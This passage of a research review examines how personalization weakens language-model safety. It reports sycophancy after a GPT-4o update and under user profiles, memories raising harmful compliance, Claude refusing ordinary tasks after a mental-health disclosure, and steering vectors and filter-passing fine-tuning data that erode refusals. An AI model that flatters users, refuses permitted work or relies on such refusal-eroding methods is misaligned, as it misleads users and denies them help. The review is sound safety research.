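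The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward the model in training. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and a user's preferences might too if they were tested one at a time.

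OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It launched the update because of the positive results from users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about topics like suicide and health.

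This update changed the model for everyone, so it wasn't strictly personalization. But a system that learns from one person's ratings could go wrong in the same way, with less chance of anyone noticing. OpenAI found the problem within days because it was monitoring a change that affected a huge number of people. If a model slowly became more flattering to a single user, they might like it more without recognizing the flattery.

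### Does safety mean more than refusing harmful requests?

If safety only means refusing harmful requests, the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues supports the view that tone is orthogonal to safety. Their warm models made more mistakes but still refused about as often. A developer who accepts this definition could let users choose any tone, as long as the model still passed its refusal tests. Under this definition, the GPT-4o update would be an embarrassing product failure, but not evidence that preferring agreeable answers conflicts with safety.

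This narrow definition is defensible. Every model makes mistakes, and if all of them counted as safety failures, switching to a cheaper model would be a safety problem. Developers also use different methods to prevent errors than to stop people from getting help with weapons. Calling both "safety" could make it harder to see which problem they have solved.

But the narrow definition leaves out serious harm. Bad medical advice from a friendly chatbot can injure someone who never made a harmful request. Users also can't easily take responsibility for this risk, because someone who chooses a warmer tone has no reason to expect more medical errors. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI broadened its own position and said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, as it already did with other safety risks.

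Under a middle position, an error counts as a safety failure only if it could plausibly hurt someone. The extra mistakes on trivia questions would then be quality problems, but the 8.6-point increase in errors on medical questions would still count. That increase is more than four times a margin of 2 points, so the warmth training in this experiment fails even this fairly narrow test. The evidence on brevity is less decisive, because Phare's questions came from satire and most of the resulting mistakes would probably hurt nobody.

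## Do facts about a user affect safety differently from tastes?

A model can apply a taste, such as a preference for short answers or a friendly tone, to almost any request. Personalized systems also store facts about users' lives, such as a hobby, an illness or money trouble, which matter only to some requests. If someone is behind on rent, a model should consider that when helping them plan a holiday but not when explaining photosynthesis. Any effect of a fact on safety should therefore depend heavily on what the user is asking about.

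### Harmful requests with and without memories

Guo and colleagues ran their memory experiments on PS-Bench, a benchmark that contains long, harmless conversation histories for ten invented users, who talked about their routines, hobbies, work and plans. After the five memory systems had saved information from these conversations, they sent the same 750 harmful requests to five models with and without the memories, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

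| Model | Without memory | With memory (lowest to highest of five systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

(Harmful-compliance rates, averaged over eight categories of harm.)

Memory raised the average rate in all 25 combinations of model and memory system, with relative increases from 15.8% to 243.7%. The largest increase came from DeepSeek-V3.2 with a system called LDAgent, partly because DeepSeek started from a low rate. DeepSeek's highest rate with memory was about the same as GPT-4o-mini's.

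More information about the user made the problem worse. With LDAgent, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from about 25% with one memory to 31% with ten. Adding a description of the user's character to the usual three memories raised the rate from 28.1% to 33.6%.

Some of the test requests are fairly mild, such as asking whether the user should sell sex or why the president is stupid. A judge might mark an answer to either as harmful even if it would hurt nobody. But memory also had large effects in more serious categories. DeepSeek answered 1% of the self-harm requests harmfully without memory, and between 20.4% and 39.8% with it.

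### Why harmless facts can weaken refusals

Guo and colleagues call their explanation intent legitimation. A model decides whether to refuse partly by inferring why the user is asking, and a remembered fact can suggest an innocent reason. In their example, a user named Audrey has talked about hiking. The model refuses a malicious request from her when it has no memory, but with memory it treats the same request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions. Claiming to be a security researcher can have a similar effect, but Audrey never offered her hobby as a reason and may not know the system retrieved it.

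The researchers looked for signs of this inside Qwen3-8B. They recorded the model's activations for clearly harmful requests and for ordinary ones, and found a direction that separated the two groups. Adding memories moved the activations for the test requests from near the harmful group towards the ordinary group.

This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The memories are harmless text, so adding them might shift the activations even if the model's assessment of the request didn't change. Repeating the measurement with irrelevant memories of the same length would help rule this out. A defense the researchers tested also provides some evidence, since reminding models not to treat memories as a justification lowered their harmful-compliance rates.

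### Does the harm match the topic of the memory?

Guo and colleagues then changed which facts the models remembered, using five themes: irritability, depression, disease, money trouble and loneliness. For each theme, they picked two users whose characters fit it and added five harmless conversations about it to each user's history. They kept the harmful requests the same. The models complied with them more often mainly when the theme matched the category of harm, such as money trouble and financial crime.

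This supports the view that conflict is localized, but the conflict depends on the combination of fact and request. Suppose a system stores ten kinds of fact, there are ten categories of harmful request, and each kind of fact weakens refusals in exactly one category. Then 90 of the 100 combinations are harmless, but no kind of fact is safe in every category, so a developer could not list any of them as always safe to remember.

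Sorting facts by how sensitive they sound wouldn't solve this. Most people would call hiking harmless and depression sensitive, but in Audrey's case the memory about hiking undid the refusal. A memory about depression may make no difference when someone asks for help with tax fraud.

The actual results are less clear-cut than the example with ten facts. Guo and colleagues compared models given each theme with models that had no memory, but ordinary memories had already raised the rates of harmful answers in most categories. With the themes added, GPT-4o with LDAgent answered 27.0% of requests about unethical behavior harmfully, compared with 13.0% without memory, although none of the five themes obviously matches that category. The model's average across all categories hardly changed, from 28.6% with ordinary memories to 29.2% with the themes. The themes therefore seem to have affected the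 distribution of harmful answers across categories more than their overall number.

Models can also use facts about a user when answering questions on unrelated topics. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions paired with stored facts from unrelated parts of the user's life. The median model used these facts inappropriately in 53% of cases, and in some of the worst examples, facts about education affected answers about health. The researchers had searched for cases that would cause this failure, so 53% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. But developers can't assume that a model will ignore a memory when the user changes the subject.

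Some users may face more risk than others. Guo and colleagues generated another 1,986 harmful requests that drew on details of users' lives, such as their plans and possessions, and tested them on Qwen3-235B with the MemOS memory system. Adding memories raised the harmful-compliance rate from 15.8% to 40.8% for Deborah, who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant emotionally. For Evan, who mostly talked about daily routines, the rate rose from 6.6% to 15.9%. Guo and colleagues conclude that emotionally dependent users are more at risk. However, both rates rose to about two and a half times their starting values, and each user had different requests, so some of the gap existed before the model had any memories. The requests also hid harmful aims behind innocent wording, which makes them closer to deliberate misuse than to ordinary personalization.

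### Facts that make models refuse more

Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, found the opposite effect in several newer models. Yildirim tested them as agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Some prompts began with a short biography of a project coordinator who liked reading, films and travel. Others added "I have a mental health condition" to the same biography.

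Most models refused more harmful tasks when given the biography, and adding the one-sentence disclosure usually raised refusals further. GPT-5.2 refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks with no biography, 52.8% with the plain biography and 59.1% with the disclosure added. These effects were modest, and some were no longer statistically significant after Yildirim corrected for multiple comparisons.

Yildirim and Guo and colleagues both tested DeepSeek-V3.2 but got opposite results. Memories at least doubled the model's harmful-compliance rate in Guo and colleagues' PS-Bench, while Yildirim's plain biography lowered its score for completing harmful tasks from 38.9% to 32.1%. This may be because the memory systems retrieved facts related to each request, which could suggest an innocent reason for it, whereas Yildirim used the same bland biography every time, which rarely suggested one. Differences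 in the tasks and scoring could also have contributed.

More refusals don't necessarily make a model better for the user. Yildirim also tested harmless versions of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of them when it had no user biography and 46.0% when the user mentioned a mental health condition. Someone who discloses an illness in passing could get less help with ordinary work.

A user's stated identity can have similarly uneven effects. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) told several older models that the user had one of 31 identities, such as a religion, a nationality or an age group. GPT-3.5 gave safer answers with any identity than with none, but the improvement varied. Across models, saying that the user was a minor typically raised safety scores, while saying they were non-binary tended to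 lower them. Extra caution with minors is sensible because the test included requests for dirty jokes, but there is no comparable reason to be less careful with non-binary users.

### Facts that make advice safer

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that giving models information about a user raised their safety scores by 43.2%, a result that Luo and colleagues cite to argue against a single safety standard for everyone. The paper's benchmark, PENGUIN, contains 14,000 scenarios in seven areas, including health, money and relationships. In one scenario, a user asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Six models answered such questions with and without a profile of the user, which might say that the user is 23 and anxious. The profiles raised the average safety score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5.

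For that score, Wu and colleagues rated how well each answer recognized risks, how empathetic it was, and how well it suited the user. The score doesn't measure whether models refuse harmful requests. Its scenarios concern vulnerable people who need good advice, whereas PS-Bench covers requests that a model should refuse no matter who asks.

Part of the improvement also comes from how it is measured. A model that doesn't know a user's age or state of mind can suit its answer to them only by luck, so it will tend to score lower on fit. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because some facts do matter to safety. Advice to take time alone after a breakup may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone with a history of self-harm.

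*CASTLE* (Jia, Lan et al., 2026) applied the same approach to students aged 7 to 22. It tested 18 models on 92,908 scenarios in Chinese and English, covering risks such as academic pressure, cheating and dependence on AI. Without a profile, no model averaged more than 2.42 out of 5. With profiles, the scores of the models it compared rose above 3.0 in several areas. The most useful single fact was whether the student had recently succeeded or failed at something. Adding it raised the average score from 2.18 to 3.90 in a test of 500 scenarios. The ranking of the models is less reliable, because Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored the answers and came first.

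These results are compatible with PS-Bench, and a single memory could produce both effects. A memory that a user is depressed may lead a model to treat a question about quitting a job as coming from someone in crisis and answer more carefully. The same memory may make the model less likely to refuse a harmful request about self-harm. Deleting the memory would remove that risk but would probably make the job advice worse.

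### Profiles, sycophancy and accuracy

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for harms that don't involve harmful requests. They used their August 2026 benchmark, PRISK, to test 13 models with a user profile, with memories of past conversations, with both, and with neither. The profiles included facts such as age, profession and health, along with the user's emotions and preferences.

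One test scored models from 0 to 100 on how well they resisted sycophancy. A profile lowered GPT-5.4's score from 76.2 to 10.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 55.1 to 0.9. Scores fell by more than half for 11 of the 13 models. Memories generally lowered scores less, and GPT-5.4 still scored 72.9 with memories alone.

Profiles also made advice narrower. With a profile, GPT-5.4 mentioned only 34.2% of the options that would be useful to the user, down from 87.4% without one. The models left out different useful options depending on the user's gender, age and physical health, among other attributes.

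On questions about math, common sense and general knowledge, profiles reduced accuracy by up to 4.3%, even though the correct answers didn't depend on the user. This loss is much smaller than the changes in sycophancy scores, but it is easier to interpret because a wrong answer to a math problem isn't a reasonable way to adapt to a user. The sycophancy judge compared each personalized answer with a general one and checked for drift towards the user's preferences, so it may have penalized some reasonable adjustments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behavior they measured could be desirable, such as adapting to a user's emotions in a companion app.

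The sycophancy in PRISK came largely from users' preferences. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side. So removing mentions of illness and money trouble from a profile would probably leave most of this sycophancy in place if the profile still recorded the user's preferences.

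## Does it matter whether a preference is prompted, steered or trained in?

A developer who wants a model to answer in bullet points can ask for them in the prompt, add a vector to the model's activations, or train the model on bulleted answers. The preference is the same each time, so any difference in safety must come from the method. The ideal experiment would apply all three methods to one preference and measure how often the model complies with harmful requests after each. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning on 50 behaviors, but it scores the answers on the intended trait, coherence and relevance, not on safety.

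The closest safety comparison, by Xiao and colleagues, covers prompting and training but not steering. In their experiments, training a model on lists weakened its refusals far more than asking for a list did. A plausible reason is that a model can ignore a preference written in the prompt when it gets a harmful request, and refuse in plain prose. Steering and training change how the model processes every request, so there is no separate instruction to ignore.

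### A reward model for each user

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) personalized reward models rather than chatbots. They started with a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each user's choices between pairs of answers. They tested the copies on RewardBench, the predecessor of the benchmark Movva and colleagues used. RewardBench checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. In its safety section, the better answer is usually a refusal of a harmful request.

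Dong and colleagues used three datasets. In P-SOUPS, simulated users differ only in the expertise, informativeness and style they want, and no safety rule restricts any of these. The second dataset contains five people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. In the third, Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models simulate the users. For comparison, the researchers also trained one shared model on everyone's choices.

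| Training | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| P-SOUPS, one model per user | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| P-SOUPS, shared model | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| Personal-LLM, one model per user | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| Personal-LLM, shared model | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| Reddit summaries, one model per user | 93% | 84% | 97% |
| Reddit summaries, shared model | 87% | 83% | 95% |

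(Share of pairs in which the reward model scored the better answer higher.)

The per-user models lost 10 points on safety after learning harmless preferences from P-SOUPS. Dong and colleagues call this kind of loss a "personalization tax". Their paper reports declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, but the average per-user model lost less than that on both, and its 20-point fall was in ordinary chat.

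The shared models weren't personalized, yet they lost more safety than the per-user models on all three datasets. This complicates the idea that personalization makes models less safe, because in these experiments fine-tuning caused the loss and personalizing made it smaller. P-SOUPS users disagree about almost every pair of answers, so the shared model was trained on contradictory choices. It predicted them no better than chance, but its safety score still fell by 22 points.

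### Conflict or forgetting?

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks the new data don't cover, which researchers call forgetting. If forgetting, rather than the preferences themselves, explains the lower safety scores, training on almost any equally unfamiliar data would have lowered them by a similar amount. If the preferences conflict with safety, safety should decline more than other abilities, and the size of the decline should depend on what the user prefers.

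The results from P-SOUPS look a lot like forgetting. Reasoning scores fell by 7 points, almost as much as safety scores, and chat scores fell by twice as much as safety. None of the three preferences would obviously make a model worse at judging reasoning.

The stable scores on Reddit summaries are weaker evidence of orthogonality than they seem. The per-user models predicted those users' choices correctly 65% of the time both before and after training. They had apparently learned very little, so there was little reason to expect them to lose anything.

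But forgetting may not fully explain the drop in safety. The per-user models became 15 points better at predicting choices on both P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, but lost 10 points of safety on the first and 4 on the second. This may be because someone who likes informative answers will rarely like refusals, which contain hardly any information. A reward model trained on that person's choices could learn to score a detailed harmful answer above a refusal. Comparing the safety scores of models for users who wanted more information with those for users who wanted less would test this, but Dong and colleagues give only one safety score per method.

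It's also uncertain how much of this would affect real users. The P-SOUPS users are synthetic, perfectly consistent and deliberately opposed to one another, while real people's preferences overlap much more. The study's main experiments used Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. A chatbot trained with one of these reward models would already have had safety training, which might limit the damage.

### Steering towards JSON and towards compliance

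Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so a steered model can't have forgotten anything. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (February 2026) tested two steering vectors that a developer might add to make a model more useful. One pushed answers towards JSON, a structured text format that software can read. They computed it by comparing a model's activations for requests like "List 3 fruits" with and without "in JSON format" added. The other was meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, and they derived it entirely from harmless instructions.

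Both vectors worked. Across three models, the share of valid JSON outputs rose from 61–69% to 69–81%, and the refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 2–18% to 0–6%.

Xiong and colleagues then sent the models 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with their original wording. With the compliance vector, Llama 3 8B's harmful-compliance rate rose from 2% to 38.5%. This increase far outweighed the possible gain in helpfulness, because the model had refused only 2% of harmless requests without the vector. The JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%, or 46 harmful answers.

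A second set of harmful requests, from SorryBench, allows a comparison of both vectors on every model.

| Model | No steering | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85% | 75% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 70% | 53% |

(Share of harmful requests refused, so lower is worse.)

The JSON vector lowered refusals by 9 points on average, compared with 17 for the compliance vector, and on Llama 2 it lowered them more than the compliance vector did. Conflict is therefore not strictly localized. The gap between the averages supports a weaker version of the localized view, in which preferences about refusing are the most dangerous but formatting preferences also reduce safety. Under that version, a developer would still need to test formatting vectors before approving them.

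The compliance vector also shows that the content of a preference can be a poor guide to its effect on safety. Wanting fewer refusals of harmless questions is reasonable and breaks no safety rule, but the vector also weakened refusals of harmful requests because it didn't distinguish between the two.

The refusal rates for Llama 3 are doubtful because two measurements disagree. The automatic detector used for the table found that the unsteered model refused 25% of the harmful requests, while a second judge found that it refused 86%. The compliance vector lowered the second judge's figure to 30%, a drop of 56 points, compared with 14 on the detector. Xiong and colleagues don't report the second judge's results for the JSON vector, so the true gap between the two vectors on this model could be much larger than the table suggests. The detector might also miss refusals written as JSON, which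 would exaggerate the damage from the JSON vector. That can't explain the HarmBench result, because the judge there looked for harmful content rather than missing refusals.

All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and few people want every answer in JSON. A vector for bullet points might do less.

### Steering towards short answers

Brevity is a more typical preference. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B towards concise answers, and its compliance with direct harmful requests rose from 2.4% to 4.6%. This 2.2-point increase is only just outside a 2-point margin, and they report no margin of error for it.

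They then searched the vector for a single direction responsible for the loss of safety, and removed it. The increase shrank to 0.2 points, while the answers stayed just as short. So brevity and the loss of safety came mostly from different parts of the vector. The preference itself may be close to orthogonal to safety, even though the vector a developer would normally compute for it isn't.

The strength of the steering can matter more than the choice of vector. Most of Li and Kasneci's experiments used vectors for traits that few users would request, such as self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Across three such vectors, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with direct harmful requests rose by an average of 0.4 points at half strength, 8.0 at full strength and 24.4 at 1.5 times full strength. On Qwen2.5-7B, the largest average increase was only 2.0 points. A company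 that gave users a slider for warmth or brevity would therefore need to test its own model at the slider's strongest setting, not just in the middle.

The same experiments help distinguish a loss of safety from general damage to the model. At full strength, the three vectors also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on grade-school math by 5.6 to 6.8 points. After Li and Kasneci removed the harmful direction from each vector, the average increase in harmful compliance fell from 8.0 points to 0.5, but the math score was still down 6.2 to 7.2 points. If the weaker refusals were only a symptom of general damage, repairing them should have improved the math score too.

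Steering can affect caveats too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviors each and measured the effects on 67 behaviors. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviors showed a side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007, so disturbing the activations at random isn't enough to cause these effects.

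A trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation in the side effects. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it state its uncertainty more often, so a user who turns thoroughness down might get fewer statements of uncertainty without asking for that. Safety-related behaviors were closely tied to this trade-off in Qwen2.5-7B but much less so in the two Gemma models, so a brevity vector that is safe on one model may not be safe on another.

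Developers might be able to spot a dangerous steering vector before using it by comparing it with the refusal direction, the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors which increased harmful compliance pointed away from this direction. But Ong and colleagues found that similarity to it didn't predict how a vector changed refusals. They used borderline requests instead of clearly harmful ones, which may explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, a vector that looks unrelated to refusals still needs a behavioral test.

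### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The concern about harmless fine-tuning goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), by Qi and colleagues. According to Xiong and colleagues, it found that a few deliberately harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that even common harmless datasets could weaken it by accident. Later papers by He and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues traced some of this damage to particular formats and styles.

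Wang, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *Safety Offset Learning* that fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data did little to weaken models' safety. They fine-tuned three models on Alpaca-Cleaned, a general set of instructions and answers, and had a judge score the models' responses to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). Llama 3.1 8B's average score on AdvBench rose from 1.01 to 1.13 after training. If every response scored either 1 or 5, an average of 1.13 would mean that about 3% were harmful.

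A different kind of harmless data did much more damage. Wang and colleagues reworded the harmless instructions to make the model more likely to refuse them, but kept the original helpful answers. After training on these examples, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.82 on AdvBench, compared with 4.64 after training on openly harmful examples. A content filter flagged none of the reworded examples, so a developer who screened only for harmful content would have approved them all.

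The most informative experiment held everything constant except how often the model refused. Wang and colleagues made four versions of the same 100 instructions and kept the answers and the amount of training the same.

| Instructions refused before training | Average harm score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the original wording gave 1.00, so fine-tuning alone did no measurable damage here. Forgetting is a poor explanation for the pattern, because all four versions had the same amount of training. The more often training replaced a refusal with an answer, the weaker the model's refusals of harmful requests became. Wang and colleagues trained only one model per version, so small differences, such as 1.62 versus 1.72, may not mean anything.

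These results are reassuring about most style preferences. Someone who wants shorter emails or more tables mainly supplies examples of requests the model would have answered anyway. The risk is greater for someone who keeps complaining about unnecessary refusals, if the system learns from the answers they should have received. The compliance vector was meant to satisfy the same reasonable wish, and trying to satisfy it did the most damage under both methods.

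A real user's data would contain far fewer such examples than the researchers' set. When these examples made up 10% of a 1,000-example dataset, the harm score after training was 1.33, compared with 2.47 when they made up all of it.

But a low rate of initial refusals doesn't guarantee that a dataset is safe. Xiao and colleagues trained models on general instructions from Dolly, and He and colleagues trained them on harmless questions paired with lists. Models have little reason to refuse either kind of prompt, yet training on either seriously weakened refusals.

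### Comparing the methods

The experiments use different tests, so the figures below show which changes had a clear effect but don't rank the methods precisely.

| Method | What changed | Effect on safety | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Xiao and colleagues) | A request for a list | Harmful compliance rose 1.5 points | 36 models, the newest from early 2025 |
| Steering (Li and Kasneci) | Shorter answers | Harmful compliance rose 2.2 points | Qwen2.5-7B |
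| Steering (Xiong and colleagues) | JSON output | Refusals fell 2 to 15 points | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B (2023–2024) |
| Steering (Xiong and colleagues) | Fewer refusals of harmless requests | Refusals fell 6 to 32 points | The same three |
| Per-user reward models (Dong and colleagues) | Expertise, informativeness and style | Safety score fell 10 points | Reward models only; main experiments on Llama 2 7B (2023) |
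| Fine-tuning (Wang and colleagues) | Ordinary harmless instructions | Harm score of 1.0 to 1.1 out of 5 | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B |
| Fine-tuning (Wang and colleagues) | Answers to harmless requests that the model tended to refuse | Harm score of 2.1 to 2.8 out of 5 | The same three |

(The harm scores are averages on AdvBench after training.)

The chatbots in the steering and fine-tuning rows are all open models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Qwen3 4B, the newest of them, had the lowest harm scores after both kinds of fine-tuning. That could mean newer safety training is more robust, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one model, which is also from a different family.

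Prompting looks safest in the one comparison that tests the same preference across methods, which is reassuring because most deployed personalization works through text. But not every text-based method is safe, as Guo and colleagues showed in their experiments with stored memories. A developer who moved a preference for lists from an adapter into the prompt would probably reduce the risk, but adding facts about the user's life to the same prompt could bring it back.

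## Why can training on harmless preferences weaken refusals?

Training a model on ordinary lists, math problems or general instructions can make it comply with harmful requests, even though nothing in the data concerns harm. This is surprising because a large model has so many weights that two unrelated changes to them should rarely interfere. Researchers have looked for the cause in the path the weights follow during training, the last layers of the network, and the first few words of an answer.

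### Why unrelated training should be safe

Suppose a model has *n* weights and its refusals depend on only *d* directions among them. Picture a fine-tuning update as an arrow of length 1 that points in a random direction. Its *n* squared coordinates add up to 1, and no direction is special, so each coordinate's square averages 1/*n*. The safety directions together therefore get

expected squared overlap = *d*/*n*

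The average overlap between a random update and 100 safety directions in a model with a billion weights is one ten-millionth. Springer and colleagues prove a version of this result and show that an overlap far above the average is very unlikely. If training on a preference for bullet points worked like a random update, developers could ignore its effect on refusals.

Training follows the gradient, the direction that most quickly improves the model on the training data, rather than a random direction, and the same network produces both the bullet points and the refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on math problems and, separately, on harmful answers, then measured how much of each update lay along the directions that earlier safety training had changed most. Yet both updates overlapped with those directions only about as much as with random ones.

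But the directions had an unusually large effect on the model's behavior. Keeping only the part of the math update that lay along them improved math scores more than keeping an equally large part along random directions. Doing the same with the update from harmful training likewise increased harmfulness more. A small overlap can therefore still matter, because a small update along these directions can change a model's behavior more than a larger one elsewhere.

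### How the path of training can curve

Springer and colleagues set out the random-update argument in order to reject it. They start from a model that already gives ideal answers to harmful requests, and define safety loss as the drop in the log-probability of those answers. Since the model starts at its best, a tiny movement in any direction costs almost nothing, and the cost of a larger one depends on curvature:

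safety loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's answers change as its weights move in each direction. If only one direction matters, with curvature λ, the formula gives λ*s*²/2 for a movement of *s* along it, so moving twice as far quadruples the result.

Springer and colleagues' main result requires three conditions. First, safety must depend on a few sharply curved directions. Second, the training gradient must have almost no component along those directions at the start of training, which is what people usually mean when they call a task unrelated to safety. Third, the gradient must turn towards those directions as the weights move, which the researchers call curvature coupling.

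A toy model with two weights shows how coupling works. Let *x* be how strongly the model favors bullet points, and let *s* be its position along a direction that affects refusals. Training lowers the first of these quantities and ignores the second:

training loss = −*x* − *cxs*

safety loss = λ*s*²/2

Both weights start at zero. Raising *x* then lowers the training loss, but changing *s* does nothing, because *cxs* is zero whenever *x* is. The first step therefore changes only *x*, the weight for bullet points. Once *x* is above zero, raising *s* also lowers the training loss, at a rate of *cx*. Since *x* is roughly equal to the training time *t*, *s* grows at a rate of *ct* and reaches *ct*²/2. The safety loss is then λ*c*²*t*⁴/8.

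For λ = 100 and *c* = 0.1, this gives:

| Training time | Movement in *x* | Movement in *s* | Share of squared length along *s* | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.06% | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25% | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1% | 2 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16. Yet at *t* = 2, 99% of the update's squared length still lies in the bullet-point direction. A developer who tested whether the preference was orthogonal to safety in parameter space would find that it almost was, and might approve it.

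More generally, safety loss early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time *t*. If the gradient had pointed partly along *s* from the beginning, *s* would have grown in proportion to *t*, and safety loss in proportion to *t*².

### Problems with the fourth-power law

The law holds only when its conditions are met. In the toy model, setting *c* to zero keeps *s* at zero however long training lasts. Springer and colleagues describe the loss of safety as inevitable, but they argue only that it follows once coupling exists. They didn't measure the coupling in any real model, because they thought it would take too much computation, and they didn't track how safety changed during training.

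The general proof also has a gap. Its curvature formula is approximate, with an allowed error proportional to *t*³. When *t* is small, *t*³ is larger than *t*⁴ (at *t* = 0.1, it is 0.001 against 0.0001), so the error could cancel the *t*⁴ growth the proof is meant to establish. The toy model avoids this problem because its safety loss depends on *s* alone. A stronger assumption about how little the other directions matter would probably repair the proof, but someone would then have to check that real models satisfy it.

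Another difficulty is that the theory's safety loss counts any change in how the model answers harmful requests. A model that learned to refuse in bullet points would therefore show a safety loss even if it still refused every time. Style preferences are supposed to change how every answer looks, so the loss from training on them could easily be mistaken for real damage.

The evidence is better for the condition that safety depends on a few sharp directions. Springer and colleagues estimated the curvature from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of it. A sample of 100 may exaggerate this concentration, since it can reveal only a limited number of directions. But *When Safety Routing Breaks* compared refusals with science questions using samples of the same size, and the sharpest directions accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with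 27% for science questions.

### Can overlap predict which training is harmful?

Springer and colleagues tested part of the theory by fine-tuning two small models, with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets. They used both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. A judge scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
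|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 math problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected as risky | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but their table has two exceptions. Llama trained with LoRA scored 1.10 after training on either the summaries or the math problems, slightly below its original 1.11. The same math problems raised Qwen's score to 3.63. Qwen's learning rate was twice as high, which has a similar effect to training for twice as long, so differences between the models may not fully explain the gap.

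To predict these scores, the researchers calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model. They compressed the change in each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers and put the result into the curvature formula. A high overlap score means the weights moved far in directions to which refusals are sensitive. The calculation requires the finished weight change, so a developer could use it to screen an adapter before release but not a user's data before training.

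With full fine-tuning, the overlap score distinguished the bad medical and financial advice from most of the harmless datasets, but it didn't clearly distinguish the Alpaca examples selected as risky. He and colleagues had selected those examples from ordinary instructions, and their riskiest selections contained many lists and math questions. This failure is important for personalization because the Alpaca examples are the dataset most like a harmless preference, while a content filter might catch the bad advice anyway.

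With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relationship with harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA creates new dominant directions in the weights, which would make curvature measured before training a poor predictor of harm. They also suggest that coupling, which the score omits, matters more under LoRA. Either explanation could be right, but until someone measures the coupling, developers can't use the theory to identify which users' adapters are dangerous.

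Even the successful predictions suggest only that moving along sensitive directions does damage. That would be true whether training curved towards those directions or headed that way from the start, so the predictions don't establish that training curves towards them.

### Does the damage start slowly?

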